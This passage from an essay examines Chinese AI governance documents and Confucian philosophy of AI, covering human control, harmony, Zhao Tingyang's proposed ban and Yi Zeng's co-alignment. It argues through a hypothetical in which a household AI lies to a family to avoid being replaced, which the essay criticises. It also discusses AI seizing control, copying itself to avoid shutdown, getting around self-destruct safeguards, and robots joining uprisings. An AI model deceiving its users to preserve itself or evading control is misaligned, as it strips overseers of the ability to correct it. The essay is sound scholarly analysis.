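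| Ethical norms (September 2021) | People with machines; also harmony as a general goal, beside fairness and security | A right to stop any AI system, and AI always under human control |
| Global AI Governance Initiative (2023) | No one; the word does not appear | AI always under human control |

### Control without harmony, 2023 to 2026

In the Global AI Governance Initiative, China's proposal for how the world should govern AI, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs describes AI's risks as unpredictable and says its governance "bears on the future of humanity". The ministry asks developers to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The Chinese text uses the same sixteen characters that the committee used in 2021 (确保人工智能始终处于人类控制之下). The drafters may have copied the sentence or happened to write it again, but they left out the committee's sentence about human-machine harmony.

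Officials evidently didn't aim to promote human-machine harmony in the initiative. This is also a problem for the official framing account, which predicts more "harmony" in texts for foreigners, because few Chinese AI documents are more obviously for foreigners than this one. The ministry instead used phrases such as "a community with a shared future for mankind". It also complained about countries that disrupt the global AI supply chain through "unilateral coercive measures", which is how Beijing usually refers to American export controls.

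TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (V1.0)* (2024), from the committee that writes China's national cybersecurity standards, clearly describes AI as a possible rival to humans. It warns that AI might in future acquire resources by itself, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and attempt "to seize control from humans".

But the warning comes last in a list of 26 risks, after biased data and stolen algorithms. In 2024 the committee classed it as an ethical risk and proposed only two technical remedies for the ethical risks as a group. Developers should filter training data and check outputs to prevent discrimination, and AI systems in key sectors should have emergency controls. The first remedy would do nothing about an AI that was trying to take over, so the committee had little planned against the danger it described.

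Version 2.0 followed in September 2025. Its authors decided on an update because AI had advanced "beyond expectation", according to Jiang (2025) in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*. They now wrote that sudden leaps in intelligence could not be ruled out and might lead to AI "vying with humanity for control", and they added a principle about preventing loss of control. Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, wrote on the internet regulator's website that the framework was meant to protect national security, social stability and humanity's long-term survival. The law professor Hong Yanqing also wrote of runaway risks that could threaten human survival.

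The second version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework has a new appendix of principles for trustworthy AI, which Sheehan and Singer of the Carnegie Endowment describe in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (2025). The first principle is a human control system at critical stages, so that people keep the final decision. The framework's other proposals include circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* compares the first version to a declaration and the second to an instruction manual, with more than 30 safety measures for different stages of a system's life, including the ability to roll a model back to an earlier version.

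The diplomatic texts changed less. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) begins by calling for "global solidarity" to get the benefits of AI while keeping it safe and reliable. This call is roughly equivalent to "Harmony and Cooperation" in the 2019 Beijing principles. Another action plan, on AI ethics, was released at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. Xinhua's *China releases action plan on international AI ethics governance* (2026) mentions "categorized and tiered risk prevention and control" among the plan's main areas.

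Xi Jinping uses similar language. In March 2026 The New York Times reported that Xi had told a meeting of Party leaders that China must not let AI "spiral out of control". In November 2026 he discussed AI with President Trump in Shenzhen. According to China's account of the talks, quoted in Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Officials had been using that phrase for five years by then.

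Neither remark is clearly about AI catastrophe. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), by CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University, found no established Chinese definition of "loss of control" (*shikong* 失控) for AI. It distinguishes two senses. In the first, a delivery robot that keeps driving into a canal is out of control because it isn't doing what anyone wants, even though a passer-by could pick it up. In the second, people can no longer manage the AI, as when it copies itself to other computers to avoid a shutdown. A leader who warns about *shikong* may mean either of these or something broader. MERICS, a German institute that studies China, writes in *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives* that the long-term challenges that worry the leadership include unemployment and changes to social ethics.

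"Human control" is also vague, because it can mean control over weapons. After the Shenzhen talks, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported in November 2026 that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. Requiring an officer to approve every air strike would be worthwhile, but it wouldn't protect anyone from a superintelligence.

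### Why the word dropped out

Between 2019 and 2026, language about control became stronger and more specific, and human-machine harmony disappeared from the most prominent texts. A shift from hope to fear among Chinese officials probably explains part of this change, since the 2025 framework describes developments in AI as surprising. But the texts mentioned control from the beginning, and there are more mundane explanations for the loss of harmony.

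Different offices wrote the texts. The expert committee on AI governance produced the 2019 principles and the 2021 norms, the foreign ministry published the 2023 initiative, and the internet regulator supervised the safety frameworks. Diplomats and cybersecurity engineers may never have liked the phrase "human-machine harmony". The fairest comparison is between texts from the same body. The expert committee used *hexie* (harmony) twice in 2019 and twice in 2021, although the second document is much longer. Its demands for control grew over the same two years, from asking for "controllable" AI to insisting on a right to stop any system.

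Another explanation is that the later texts are more practical. A safety engineer can test whether a stop button works, but it is much less clear how she would test whether a hospital's scheduling software was in harmony with the nurses. China's new rules for ethics reviews of AI projects illustrate this. According to an October 2025 article in the Xinmin Evening News, a Shanghai newspaper, reviewers have to concentrate on fairness, controllability and trustworthiness, transparency, traceable responsibility, and staff qualifications, a list that doesn't include harmony. Digital Watch's *China AI ethics draft translated by Georgetown’s CSET* reports that a final trial version of the rules came out in April 2026. The draft set a normal limit of 72 hours for emergency reviews.

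The word "harmony" still appears in settings where no one has to test anything. *Rules sought for AI-human coexistence* (Zou, 2025) reports that experts at the Beijing Forum, an academic conference, called in November 2025 for "civilizational harmony" and for frameworks that would let humanity and AI coexist. Civilizational harmony is harmony among human societies, as in Beijing's twelfth principle. The speakers who wanted coexistence with AI also said rules were urgently needed.

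### How much the wording reveals

Sheehan and Singer argue that the 2025 safety framework belongs with China's diplomacy if it was mainly addressed to foreigners, but is more likely to reflect its drafters' real views if it was addressed to Chinese ministries and companies. Both versions came out in English as well as Chinese, which is some evidence of a foreign audience. But the regulator released the second version at a domestic cybersecurity event a week before the United Nations General Assembly, then took a different and vaguer proposal to the UN. Chinese standards bodies had also already begun turning the first version into technical standards. Sheehan and Singer conclude that the framework is mostly for domestic readers, which makes its warning about AI vying for control harder to dismiss as a show for foreigners.

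Chinese officials may sincerely worry about AI catastrophe and still treat it as a low priority. The framework isn't binding, and China's binding rules on AI have so far mostly dealt with politically sensitive content. Sheehan and Singer judge that Beijing gives more weight to developing AI than to its risks, in both what it says and what it does. They also note that an AI that escaped human control would escape the Party's control. Officials therefore have a reason to want to prevent this that doesn't depend on Confucian ethics and may have little to do with concern for humanity. A rule that burdened Chinese companies, such as a binding duty to stop training a model that fails a test for loss of control, would be a better sign of how worried officials are.

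These texts can't show what the Chinese public thinks about AI, because a few dozen experts wrote them, usually after long consultations that would have removed unusual views. That limits the case against the harmony explanation as well as the case for it. The public could be calm even if the drafters are worried, and it could be calm for Confucian reasons that never reached a standards committee. But the texts do undermine one common piece of evidence for the explanation. The "Harmony and Cooperation" clause, often cited to show that Chinese people see AI as a partner, is about human organizations, and the texts that do mention human-machine harmony also include demands for control.

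They also add to the evidence that people in China can express a fear of AI catastrophe fairly safely. In September 2024, a national standards committee said that AI might try to seize control from humans, so a Chinese blogger who writes the same thing can now cite the committee.

The government's repeated promises to keep AI "always under human control" may even help keep the public calm. They encourage the kind of trust that parents expressed to The New York Times about AI toys, whether or not the government knows how to fulfill them.

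## Whether Confucian ethics treats AI as a partner

Philosophers disagree about what a Confucian owes to a machine, a question the committees that wrote China's AI principles never had to decide. Some would care for advanced AI much as they care for other people, while others would rather keep it out of family life. Nearly all of them are recommending an attitude to AI rather than reporting what people feel. But the harmony explanation depends on Confucian thought presenting AI as a partner, and these philosophers' arguments are the best test of whether it does.

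### Chenyang Li and the end of humanity

Chenyang Li, whose theory of harmony has already come up, makes one of the most careful cases for partnership in a chapter of the English edition of Bing Song's book. The contents list in Warp, Weft, and Way's *New Book* gives the chapter's title as "The Artificial Intelligence Challenge and the End of Humanity". The chapter is not about AI catastrophe. Li expects humans to survive as a species, and thinks that what is ending is their claim to be special. ("End" can also mean purpose, and Li argues that AI should serve human purposes.)

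On Li's account, people have already lost several grounds for claiming to be special. Copernicus moved the earth out of the centre of the universe, Darwin put humans among the animals, and Freud argued that reason governs only a small part of the mind. Intelligence remained, but AI is now removing that ground too. Li thinks the Confucian grounds also fail. Mencius thought that people differ from animals because they can't bear to see suffering, but engineers can program a robot to stop work when it detects suffering. Xunzi thought that people are special because they form communities, but military robots can coordinate as well. Li thinks somebody will be able to build whatever trait people suggest next. Li admits that the loss is irreversible but doesn't mourn it, because people never had the essence they believed in.

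A robot that stops when it detects suffering may only be imitating compassionate behavior, just as a smoke detector reacts to fire without feeling distress. Mencius would probably want to know whether the robot feels anything.

Li then turns to graded love, which has three levels, for things, people and family. Li reads these as cumulative, so that care for people includes everything owed to things, and affection for family includes both. A robot would normally start at the lowest level, like a bicycle. But some AI systems make decisions that matter morally, as a self-driving car does if it has to choose whom to hit. Li concludes that some of these systems are, in varying degrees, candidates for the middle level, alongside other people.

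This lets Confucians give a machine some standing without treating it as an equal, since they already accept that people differ in moral attainment. Followers of Immanuel Kant lack that option. Kant based morality on reason, so for a Kantian a machine is either a rational being or not, and if it is, it is everyone's equal. The Confucian approach seems to have an advantage if AI systems turn out to be as varied as Li expects, from barely intelligent gadgets to humanoid robots.

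However, an AI's ability to make moral decisions is no reason to be less cautious about it. A burglar also makes moral decisions, and although Confucians count him as a person and would treat him humanely, they would still protect their homes from him.

The proposals in Li's chapter include two principles for advanced AI: its primary goal must be to benefit humanity, and rules based on that goal must govern what it does. An AI may look after its own interests, but humanity's come first. A human partner who accepted these terms would be more like a servant. The terms also fit awkwardly with Li's theory of harmony, which rules out domination and gives each party its due. Li (2025), in *A Fundamental Difference between Virtuous Humans and Virtuous Robotic AI Systems*, may ease the problem by arguing that a robot can show virtue but still differs fundamentally from a virtuous human, partly because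 people design it for specific functions. Perhaps people don't wrong a robot by keeping it to the job they built it for, but that makes it less like a partner and more like a tool, such as a bicycle.

### A humane heart or good rules

Li describes two Confucian ways to make AI ethical. The first comes from Mencius, who held that everyone is born with a humane heart that they need to develop. Engineers would give a robot a substitute for this heart, an overriding principle against hurting humans, other living things or other robots. Li thinks this suits medical robots best.

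The second approach comes from Xunzi, who thought that people's natural tendencies are bad and lead to chaos, and that people become good only by learning rules devised by sages. Engineers would give a robot rules for its work, much as drivers have traffic rules. Li observes that all machine ethics is ultimately Xunzian, because even a robot with a Mencian heart would have got it from an engineer.

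Li says that a robot built on Xunzi's approach alone wouldn't need an overriding principle to protect humanity, and would pursue whatever goals people gave it. This may be fine for a warehouse robot, but a system much more capable than people could obey every rule and still destroy something that nobody had thought to write a rule about. That is close to what those who fear AI catastrophe have in mind. Li's final proposal avoids this by basing the rules on humanity's benefit, but it depends on engineers getting a machine to care about that benefit, which Confucius did not explain how to do.

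Xunzi also explained why he ranked humans as the most precious beings under heaven. Fire and water have energy but no life, plants have life but no awareness, and animals have awareness but no sense of what is right. Humans have all of these. They are weaker than oxen and slower than horses but make use of both, which Xunzi attributed to the human ability to form communities, which animals lack. Li cites the ranking as another claim to human distinctiveness that AI has undermined. But if humans use oxen because humans are better organized, machines that organized themselves better than humans might end up using humans.

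### Confucians who limit the partnership

Seok (2024), in *Digital Confucius and Virtuous AI*, reports that many Confucian scholars would consider "Confucian AI" a contradiction in terms. They can point to Confucius's remark that a morally cultivated person is not a vessel (Analects 2.12), meaning a tool with a fixed use. A program that produced virtuous behaviour on demand would be such a vessel. The philosopher Sor-Hoon Tan objects that AI replaces interactions between people with ones that involve no real relationship. Seok is more hopeful, and suggests training AI for particular roles and relationships so that it doesn't treat every user as a stranger.

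The chapter before Li's in Song's book is Gan Chunsong's *Artificial Intelligence, Emotion, and Order*. Gan links emotion to order, and argues elsewhere that Confucians base moral agreement on feeling. In *“感”与人类共识的形成*, Gan (2021) explains that Confucians have long believed that beings of the same kind (*lei* 类) have an inborn ability to feel with one another. Gan is discussing how nations might understand each other, and doesn't mention AI. But if the ability comes from being the same kind of creature, a machine has no obvious claim to it, however well it talks. This would help explain why Gan thinks children lose something when an AI replaces a teacher.

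*Too Perfect to Be Like a Human?*, an article on health care, applies a similar idea to machines. It argues that AI can only simulate emotional care, because it has neither authentic emotions nor a virtuous character and can't create the emotional resonance that Confucians expect between people. Fu (2026), in *见与未见*, is more optimistic about what engineers could build, and proposes Confucian empathy, which starts from seeing another's situation with one's own eyes, as a model for AI systems that have bodies.

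Daniel Bell, a political theorist who writes about Confucianism, seems to see AI as an aid to human relationships rather than a partner. In *How Confucian Communism Can (and Should) Inform Human-Machine Interaction*, Bell (2026) expects Confucians to welcome self-driving cars because families could have intimate conversations on the way. He expects them to welcome robot carers that give elderly people more time with their loved ones, but to worry about elderly people growing fond of the robots. He suggests making the robots ugly to discourage this attachment. He accepts AI teachers only as a "necessary second choice" where human ones aren't available, partly because a good Confucian teacher also eats, drinks and sings with the students after class.

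Other Confucian writers draw the line in different places:

- Wang (2026), in *A Confucian Critique of AI (Perpetual) Friendship*, objects to chatbots that promise users they will never be alone. Confucians value solitude because people examine themselves in it, and only people who have done so can be real friends.
- Fan Ruiping holds that sex robots are tools and can't be perfect partners. Xu (2024), in *性爱工具而非完美伴侣*, asks whether this would still be true of a lifelike robot that also gave emotional support and did the housework.
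- *Algorithmic Morality and Moral Decision Making for Automated Vehicles* argues from Confucian ethics that an algorithm can never replace a human moral agent, and would keep fully driverless cars to closed roads built for them.

Stephen Angle's chapter in Song's book is titled "Can Artificial Intelligence Lead Us to Genuine Virtue?" Pak-Hang Wong's work shows why this question is hard for a Confucian. In *Rituals and Machines*, Wong (2019) discusses the philosopher Shannon Vallor's worry about what she calls moral deskilling. Nurses learn to comfort patients by doing it, so if robots do the comforting, fewer people will learn how. Wong also mentions the suggestion that voice assistants make children rude by giving them what they want however they ask.

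Wong's remedy is to "ritualize" machines. Confucians think that people become good by growing up among shared practices, with public standards for how to greet, thank and care for each other. If machines disrupt those practices, telling individuals to choose their devices more wisely isn't enough. A voice assistant that waited for "please" would be a very small step toward ritualizing machines. In a later chapter, *Why Confucianism Matters in Ethics of Technology*, Wong argues more generally that ritual communicates attitudes, forms character and has an aesthetic side, and that people should consider all three when judging a technology.

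This is a good answer to moral deskilling, but it concerns how machines affect people's character. If the assistant were planning serious harm, the child's good manners wouldn't prevent it.

### Robots with roles

In the boldest proposal for partnership, Kim and Strudler would assign robots role obligations instead of rights, as Seok explains. They start from a video in which Boston Dynamics employees kicked a humanoid robot called Atlas and hit it with a hockey stick. Kim and Strudler treat the engineer and the robot as a team, whereas a defender of robot rights would ask whether the employees had violated Atlas's rights. Kicking Atlas to test its balance may be part of the team's work, but kicking it for fun would damage the engineer's character.

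Kim and Strudler call the members of such a team "rites-bearers", agents who take part in shared practices that express how they regard each other. In their basketball example, if a player fails to pass to an unmarked teammate, the whole team can complain, but the teammate doesn't claim a right to the ball. Kim and Strudler think talk of rights turns people and robots into opponents, and talk of rites makes robots less likely to end up fighting people or giving them orders.

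They do allow a robot to be a partner and even a boss, giving orders if it is more competent than the people it works with and is committed to the good of everyone involved. Their example is a warehouse system that directs human workers, who must be free to object. They also quote a passage in which Confucius calls a disciple a vessel, specifically a jade one used in sacrifices, and they take it to mean that a role in ritual can make someone sacred. Critics of Confucian AI quote the other vessel passage to exclude machines, so the Analects alone won't settle the matter.

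Kim and Strudler ask what happens if robots don't consider humans their teammates. They suggest that shared rituals could help bring humans and robots together, and that engineers would need to build AI that can recognize when it is part of a team, but they say they can't offer a technical solution. They concede that the Confucian model works only in communities that resemble teams, such as families, and that people should fall back on rights elsewhere. A powerful AI that belonged to a foreign army would be on only that army's team.

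JeeLoo Liu, a philosopher in California, goes furthest in turning Confucian virtues into instructions. Liu (2023), in *Confucian Robotic Ethics*, proposes seven rules, which in shortened form are:

1. Fulfil your assigned role first and foremost.
2. Don't do to people what they would most dislike if you have another option.
3. Speak and act in a trustworthy way.
4. Be flexible, and choose what suits the situation.
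5. Be humble.
6. Respect your task and the person you are talking to.
7. Help people who are trying to become better, and refuse to help with anything immoral.

Liu tests the rules on the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. A robot driving the trolley should divert it, because that is the driver's job, but a robot that happens to be passing should do nothing. The first rule gives a powerful machine a narrow job and no general permission to improve the world, which seems a sensible precaution. Liu's second rule is looser. She allows that people may dislike severe injustice even more than physical harm, so robots with suitable roles and priorities could conceivably join an uprising against it. A robot that could decide when a government had become unjust enough to resist would probably worry that government,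 and it would worry most people who fear losing control of AI.

*中国国内のAI倫理研究の現状について* (Hou, 2022), a Japanese-language review of AI ethics in China, reports that Chinese scholars have debated Liu's proposal, as well as whether a future AI could become an independent subject and how dangerous that would be. So work like Liu's has readers in China, but they are scholars arguing about what to build. Even Bell, who describes China's political culture as "Confucian Communism", infers from Confucian ideals what Confucians would welcome and doesn't report asking any.

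### A household AI that lies

Suppose the Lin family has a very capable AI. It manages the grandmother's pills, pays the bills and teaches the nine-year-old fractions. The parents decide to replace it with a cheaper system at the end of the month. The AI reads their messages and tells them that the grandmother has been waking at night, confused and asking for it. In fact, she has been sleeping well. The parents keep the AI, the pills arrive on time, and nobody quarrels.

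A clever AI that wanted to keep running could defend the lie with Liu's own rules. Its role duties seem to include staying on, since it can't hand out pills if it is switched off. To make the second rule work, Liu suggests giving a robot a scale of preferences in which damage to itself counts as bad. Her third rule doesn't forbid every lie, because she thinks lying is sometimes virtuous. Liu would certainly reject this defence, since she includes trustworthiness precisely so that robots won't deceive people.

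Liu retells a story from the Analects that offers a better model of loyalty. Ziwen became prime minister three times without showing joy and lost the post three times without showing resentment. Each time he lost it, he explained his policies to his successor. Confucius called him loyal (5.19). A loyal household AI would tell the Lins frankly if it thought the cheaper system was a mistake. If they went ahead anyway, it would give the new system the pill schedule and mention that the boy still adds the denominators.

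It also matters who gave the AI its role. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2025) points out that a relationship between a person and an AI has a third party, the company that provides the AI and shapes how it behaves. If the company trained the Lins' AI to keep customers, the lie might be loyal service to the company. Liu sees part of this danger and refuses to give robots filial piety, the devotion children owe their parents, because a robot with a special bond to its designers could be very dangerous. But "fulfil your assigned role" is poor guidance when the family and the company have assigned different roles.

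The AI's observance of ritual doesn't reveal the lie either. The AI may wish the grandmother good night in the right tone and tell her who is at the door, but Confucius would say that such courtesy is worthless without real concern for her. Kim and Strudler discuss a figure in the Analects who pretends to be good. Confucius calls him a thief of virtue. They argue that robots needn't be like him, since they don't have to claim feelings they lack. The Lins' AI is like him, because it claims to be worried about the grandmother when it is worried about itself.

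Bella Pei Wang explains that Confucians consider a person's conduct when alone the best test of character, because petty people do wrong in secret and cover it up. This would be an excellent test for an AI, but the Lins see only how it behaves in front of them, so they would need reliable records of what it does at other times, or an outside inspector.

Families may find it hard to be suspicious of AI. In *Philosophizing in the Era of AI* (2025), the Korean philosopher Heisook Kim predicts that AI will take on roles like those of family members, and that people who see their machines this way may expect them to be faithful and honest. She also suggests that it may not matter much whether a machine's emotions are real, since nobody can be sure that another person's are either. She may be right about affection, but the Lins need an AI that really is honest.

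The lie keeps the house peaceful, so it serves harmony in the everyday sense. There is no harmony in Chenyang Li's sense, because the parents can't correct a fault they don't know about and the AI has taken a decision that belonged to them. If they value a quiet home above everything else, they may be less inclined to check what the AI tells them, whereas the older idea of harmony would give them a reason to keep checking.

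If the Lins find out, they may still have duties to the AI under graded love. On Li's view, it might have enough standing to deserve a hearing or a chance to reform. The Lins could give it a hearing without leaving it in charge of the pills.

### Whether a partner is a safe partner

Confucian ethics can clearly explain what the AI did wrong, but the parents still believe the story about the bad nights. The same would be true of an AI that ran a country's power stations and misled its engineers. A relational ethic describes how a trustworthy AI would behave and how people should treat one, but whether a particular AI is trustworthy depends on how its makers trained it and whether anyone can check.

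A defender could answer that engineers might train AI in Confucian virtues until deception became rare. Seok considers this kind of training practical, and it might help. But people would then have reason to feel calm because of tests of the trained AI, and equally good test results for a Kantian machine should reassure them just as much. Confucian ethics could help make AI safe in this way without showing that AI is already safe.

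Some philosophers in this debate are openly worried. Zhao Tingyang calls endless technological progress an "uncertain gamble" in the title of his chapter in Song's book. Liu wants Confucian robots partly because she thinks the alternative could be very dangerous. She ends her case for them by warning that AI will far surpass people intellectually, and that it might one day threaten human survival unless it is also morally superior.

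## Chinese thinkers and scientists who fear catastrophe

Zhao Tingyang and Yi Zeng both draw on Chinese philosophy, and neither treats it as a reason not to worry about AI. The 2020 Chinese edition of Bing Song's book opens with Zhao's chapter on the gamble of endless technological progress. It ends, according to the Berggruen Institute's contents list, with Zeng's chapter on building a harmonious society of humans and AI. Only Zhao's title suggests a fear of AI catastrophe, but in 2023 Zeng told the United Nations Security Council that AI could cause human extinction.

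### Zhao Tingyang's case for a ban

Zhao, a philosopher in Beijing, thinks even a very capable AI would be safe as long as it had no self-awareness, by which he means the ability to reflect on its own rules and decide to change them. He doesn't fear machines merely for outperforming people at something, as cranes do at lifting. But a self-aware super-AI would have its own interests and the power to pursue them. Zhao considers humans the most dangerous creatures on earth because they can reflect and choose, so he regards a far more powerful machine with the same ability as a mortal threat.

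He doesn't expect self-awareness to appear by itself as machines improve. Viruses and fish have evolved to be almost perfect at what they do without becoming any more reflective. Zhao thinks scientists would probably have to add self-awareness on purpose, which means they can also decide not to. (He also thought that existing AI couldn't create anything new, a claim that has aged badly now that AI systems solve open problems in mathematics.)

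Zhao expects that teaching ethics to powerful AI will not make it safe, though many engineers hope it will. People hold conflicting values, so a machine that learned one group's values might despise everyone else. Rules that protect humans would also get in the way of a machine with its own interests, and Zhao expects the machine to treat those rules as a virus and delete them. This argument assumes that the machine's interests are separate from the values people give it. If engineers got the machine to care about people, it would have no more reason to delete that concern than a mother has to take a pill that would stop her loving her children. Whether engineers can do this reliably is a separate question.

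Zhao then looks for safeguards that don't depend on the machine's goodwill. Energy would have to be so plentiful that humans and AI never competed for it. Engineers would also have to install a self-destruct program that went off if the AI tried to alter its own code, including the self-destruct program. Zhao admits that this is a philosopher's fancy, and he finds two problems with it. A machine able to reflect on its code might find a way around the program. It might also go mad and want to destroy itself, and by then people could depend on it so completely that its destruction would ruin them too. He concludes that the only sure protection is to ban all-powerful AI capable of self-reflection.

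The ban is based on *shengsheng* (生生), a phrase from the Book of Changes that means roughly the continuance and flourishing of life. Zhao reads it as a limit on everything people do. They may make whatever helps life continue, but nothing that could destroy the species. In support, he cites ancient lists of inventions, such as nets, farm tools, boats and houses, and argues that people made all of them to survive. He also prefers the theory that the ancient character for "make" (*zuo* 作) shows a foot pushing down a plough, although more scholars think it shows someone making a collar.

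Roger Ames used the nets and farm tools in the Book of Changes to argue that Confucians have always absorbed new technology, and Song quoted the book's German translator to explain why Chinese people don't panic. If the same book can support both calm and a ban, knowing that someone grew up with its ideas won't help much in predicting whether they fear AI.

*Shengsheng* needs more detail to work as a rule for policy. Zhao doesn't specify how likely a disaster must be before a technology is off limits, and one can imagine almost any powerful technology ending the species. But a reader who thinks super-AI has even a one in fifty chance of killing everyone can see his point without a precise threshold.

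### Relational rationality and Confucian improvement

A ban would work only if almost every country obeyed it. Zhao doubts that they would, because countries acting sensibly in their own interest can produce a terrible result for everyone. Suppose two companies are each deciding whether to build a super-AI. If neither builds it, each makes a profit of 5. If only one builds it, the builder makes 8 and the other makes 1. If both build it, they cut corners and cause a lot of damage, and each makes 2. Building is more profitable whatever the other company does (8 instead of 5, or 2 instead of 1), so both build and make 2 each, although they would have made 5 each if neither had.

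People who follow what Zhao calls *relational rationality* try first to minimize the harm they do to each other, and only then to maximize their own gains. Two companies that reasoned this way would both hold off. Each could still gain 3 by cheating, so Zhao also wants a world constitution and a political system to enforce it. He calls this system *tianxia* ("all under heaven"), after an ancient Chinese term for the world. No such system exists, and an authority strong enough to stop AI research everywhere would be hard to correct.

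He judges whether a change is good for society by whether it is a *Confucian improvement*, meaning that it makes everyone better off. He contrasts this with a Pareto improvement, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, which makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. Suppose Ms Luo and Mr Han own neighbouring noodle shops and each earns 10,000 yuan a month. The table shows what they would earn after three possible changes, in thousands of yuan.

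| Change | Luo | Han | Pareto improvement? | Confucian improvement? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo gets an AI system that cuts her costs | 16 | 10 | Yes | No |
| They share a simpler system | 13 | 12 | Yes | Yes |
| Luo gets a system that draws away Han's customers | 20 | 8 | No | No |

The first change leaves Han no better or worse off, so it passes Pareto's test but fails Zhao's, which requires that both neighbours benefit. The second change benefits both, though their joint income is 1,000 yuan lower than under the first. Zhao's test doesn't require equal gains, so a change that brought Luo a fortune and Han one extra yuan would pass. Economists already call a change that benefits everyone a strict Pareto improvement, so Zhao adds only the demand that society insist on such changes.

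This demand matters for another of Zhao's fears. If AI and gene editing let a small class live for centuries while everyone else lived as before, the change would pass Pareto's test. Zhao expects riots and war to follow, and thinks such a war might destroy humanity before a super-AI could.

Confucian improvement doesn't by itself rule out super-AI, since a benevolent one might make everybody richer. Zhao objects even to a benevolent super-AI, because people would have created their own ruler and would live without any say over their existence. Chenyang Li would probably call this domination, even if it were pleasant.

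### How Confucian the argument is

Zhao's ban depends on the claims that a self-aware super-AI is possible, would put itself first, and might get past any safeguard. None of these claims comes from Confucius. Zhao draws on Alan Turing and the logician Kurt Gödel to argue for them. The moral premise, that people must not gamble with the survival of the species, has a classical source in the Book of Changes, but that text belongs to the Daoist tradition as well as the Confucian one. A follower of Kant could also accept the premise without relying on the concept of *shengsheng*.

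Zhao also draws on Daoism and Buddhism. He hopes that any super-AI will have no emotions or values, since a mind without preferences has no reason to be cruel, and he compares such a mind to the Buddha nature and to a line in the Zhuangzi about losing oneself. He warns with the story of the Monkey King, the hero of the novel *Journey to the West*. The gods shut him under a mountain and still thought him dangerous, and he stopped being a threat only when he attained Buddhahood. Zhao thinks it would be reckless for humans to create a being like him.

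The most Confucian part of the chapter starts from relational personhood, the same idea Pak-Hang Wong used to argue that a robot could earn a place among persons. Zhao uses it to argue that machines could deprive people of their personhood. Zhao fears that if machines supply every service, people will stop needing one another, lose interest in one another, and lead dehumanized lives.

### Yi Zeng's conditional harmony

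Yi Zeng's position is harder to classify. He is an AI researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who led the drafting of the Beijing AI Principles and, as an expert member, contributed to the national principles and the 2021 norms. In 2020 he held something close to the harmony explanation. On a slide from that year, he sorted ideas about AI into tools, partners, and competitors or enemies, and a label seems to attribute the last idea to most Western countries. He called his own approach "Harmonious AI", a name he had also given to the principles that Danit Gal described. Zeng (2021) also complained that some countries mistakenly assumed AI was a zero-sum game.

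The 2020 slides already contain a less comforting example. Chinese delivery companies used software that gave riders less and less time to make deliveries. If one rider could go faster, the software required the others to do the same and fined those who were late, so riders risked their lives in traffic to keep up. Zeng pointed out that the software didn't know what it means to kill someone. It could get riders killed even though it was neither their partner nor their enemy.

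Zeng, Enmeng Lu and Kang Sun then drafted a fuller code for living with superintelligence, the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance's *Principles on Symbiosis for Natural Life and Living AI* (2023). The three expect humans to lose their place at the top of the "intelligence pyramid" and to share society with at least eight other major forms of life, including digital humans and artificial plants. The principles require a superintelligence to obey the law and not to harm humans or stand by while they come to harm. Humans, in turn, must not do to AI what they wouldn't want AI to do to them, which extends one of Confucius's best-known rules to machines.

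Harmony in this code is conditional. The drafters warn that if humans can't live in harmony with existing life, new and more intelligent forms of life are less likely to live in harmony with humans. By this reasoning, factory farming makes harmony with AI less likely. More hopefully, they think a superintelligence will probably surpass people in empathy and altruism, as in everything else. This doesn't follow, because understanding people's feelings doesn't make someone kind, as skilled con men show.

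Under the code, humans also should not threaten the survival of AGI and superintelligence for their own benefit, unless coexistence poses an extreme existential risk to humanity. That exception is sensible, but by the time people were sure that a superintelligence was that dangerous, they might no longer be able to stop it.

Zeng and colleagues, including the computer scientist Feifei Zhao, took this problem more seriously in *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society* (2025). They warn that superintelligence could escape human control and do irreversible, catastrophic harm. Researchers usually try to prevent this through alignment, or getting AI to follow human intentions and values. Zeng and colleagues think that imposing human values from one side will fail, because a superintelligence would have no good reason to keep them. They propose that humans and AI shape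 their values together, which they call "co-alignment".

Zeng and colleagues propose combining external oversight with intrinsic alignment. In external oversight, automated tools examine an AI's internal workings for signs that its values differ from people's and correct any differences, while humans set red lines and keep the final decision. In intrinsic alignment, engineers build the AI to care about others. They first give it a sense of self, so that it learns what harms it and what its actions cause. It then learns to tell itself apart from others, to work out what they think and feel, and to share their feelings. Zeng and colleagues hope that moral behaviour will develop from this, as they believe it did in mammals from care for their young. They compare the work to teaching a child and want engineers to start now, while AI is still controllable.

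They admit that each half needs the other. An AI that understands what people think is better at both helping and deceiving them, so empathy without oversight isn't safe. Oversight alone is unlikely to control a system much cleverer than its overseers. But the two halves may conflict. If humans keep the final decision, the AI isn't an equal author of the shared values, and if it becomes one, it could negotiate away the red lines.

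The paper draws little on Confucianism. Zeng and colleagues cite Wang Yangming, a Ming dynasty Neo-Confucian who summed up his teaching in four sentences about good and evil, and apply his teaching to language models. Before training, a model contains neither good nor evil, and training on human data gives it both. Human feedback is then supposed to make it know good from evil, but they think it can't really know anything because it doesn't understand. They leave out Wang's last sentence, about doing good and getting rid of evil, which is what someone worried about superintelligence would most want it to have mastered. For how to build a moral machine, they rely on neuroscience and psychology.

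Zeng and Zhao Tingyang both believe that AI catastrophe is possible, but they disagree sharply about self-awareness. Zhao thinks it is what would make a powerful AI deadly, while Zeng thinks an AI can never be moral without it. If Zhao is right, Zeng's research programme is extremely dangerous. Zeng and colleagues write that there is "no guarantee" that superintelligence will live in harmony with humans. Their belief in harmony does not reassure them, because they think people must achieve it in order to survive.

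### What Zeng has warned about in public

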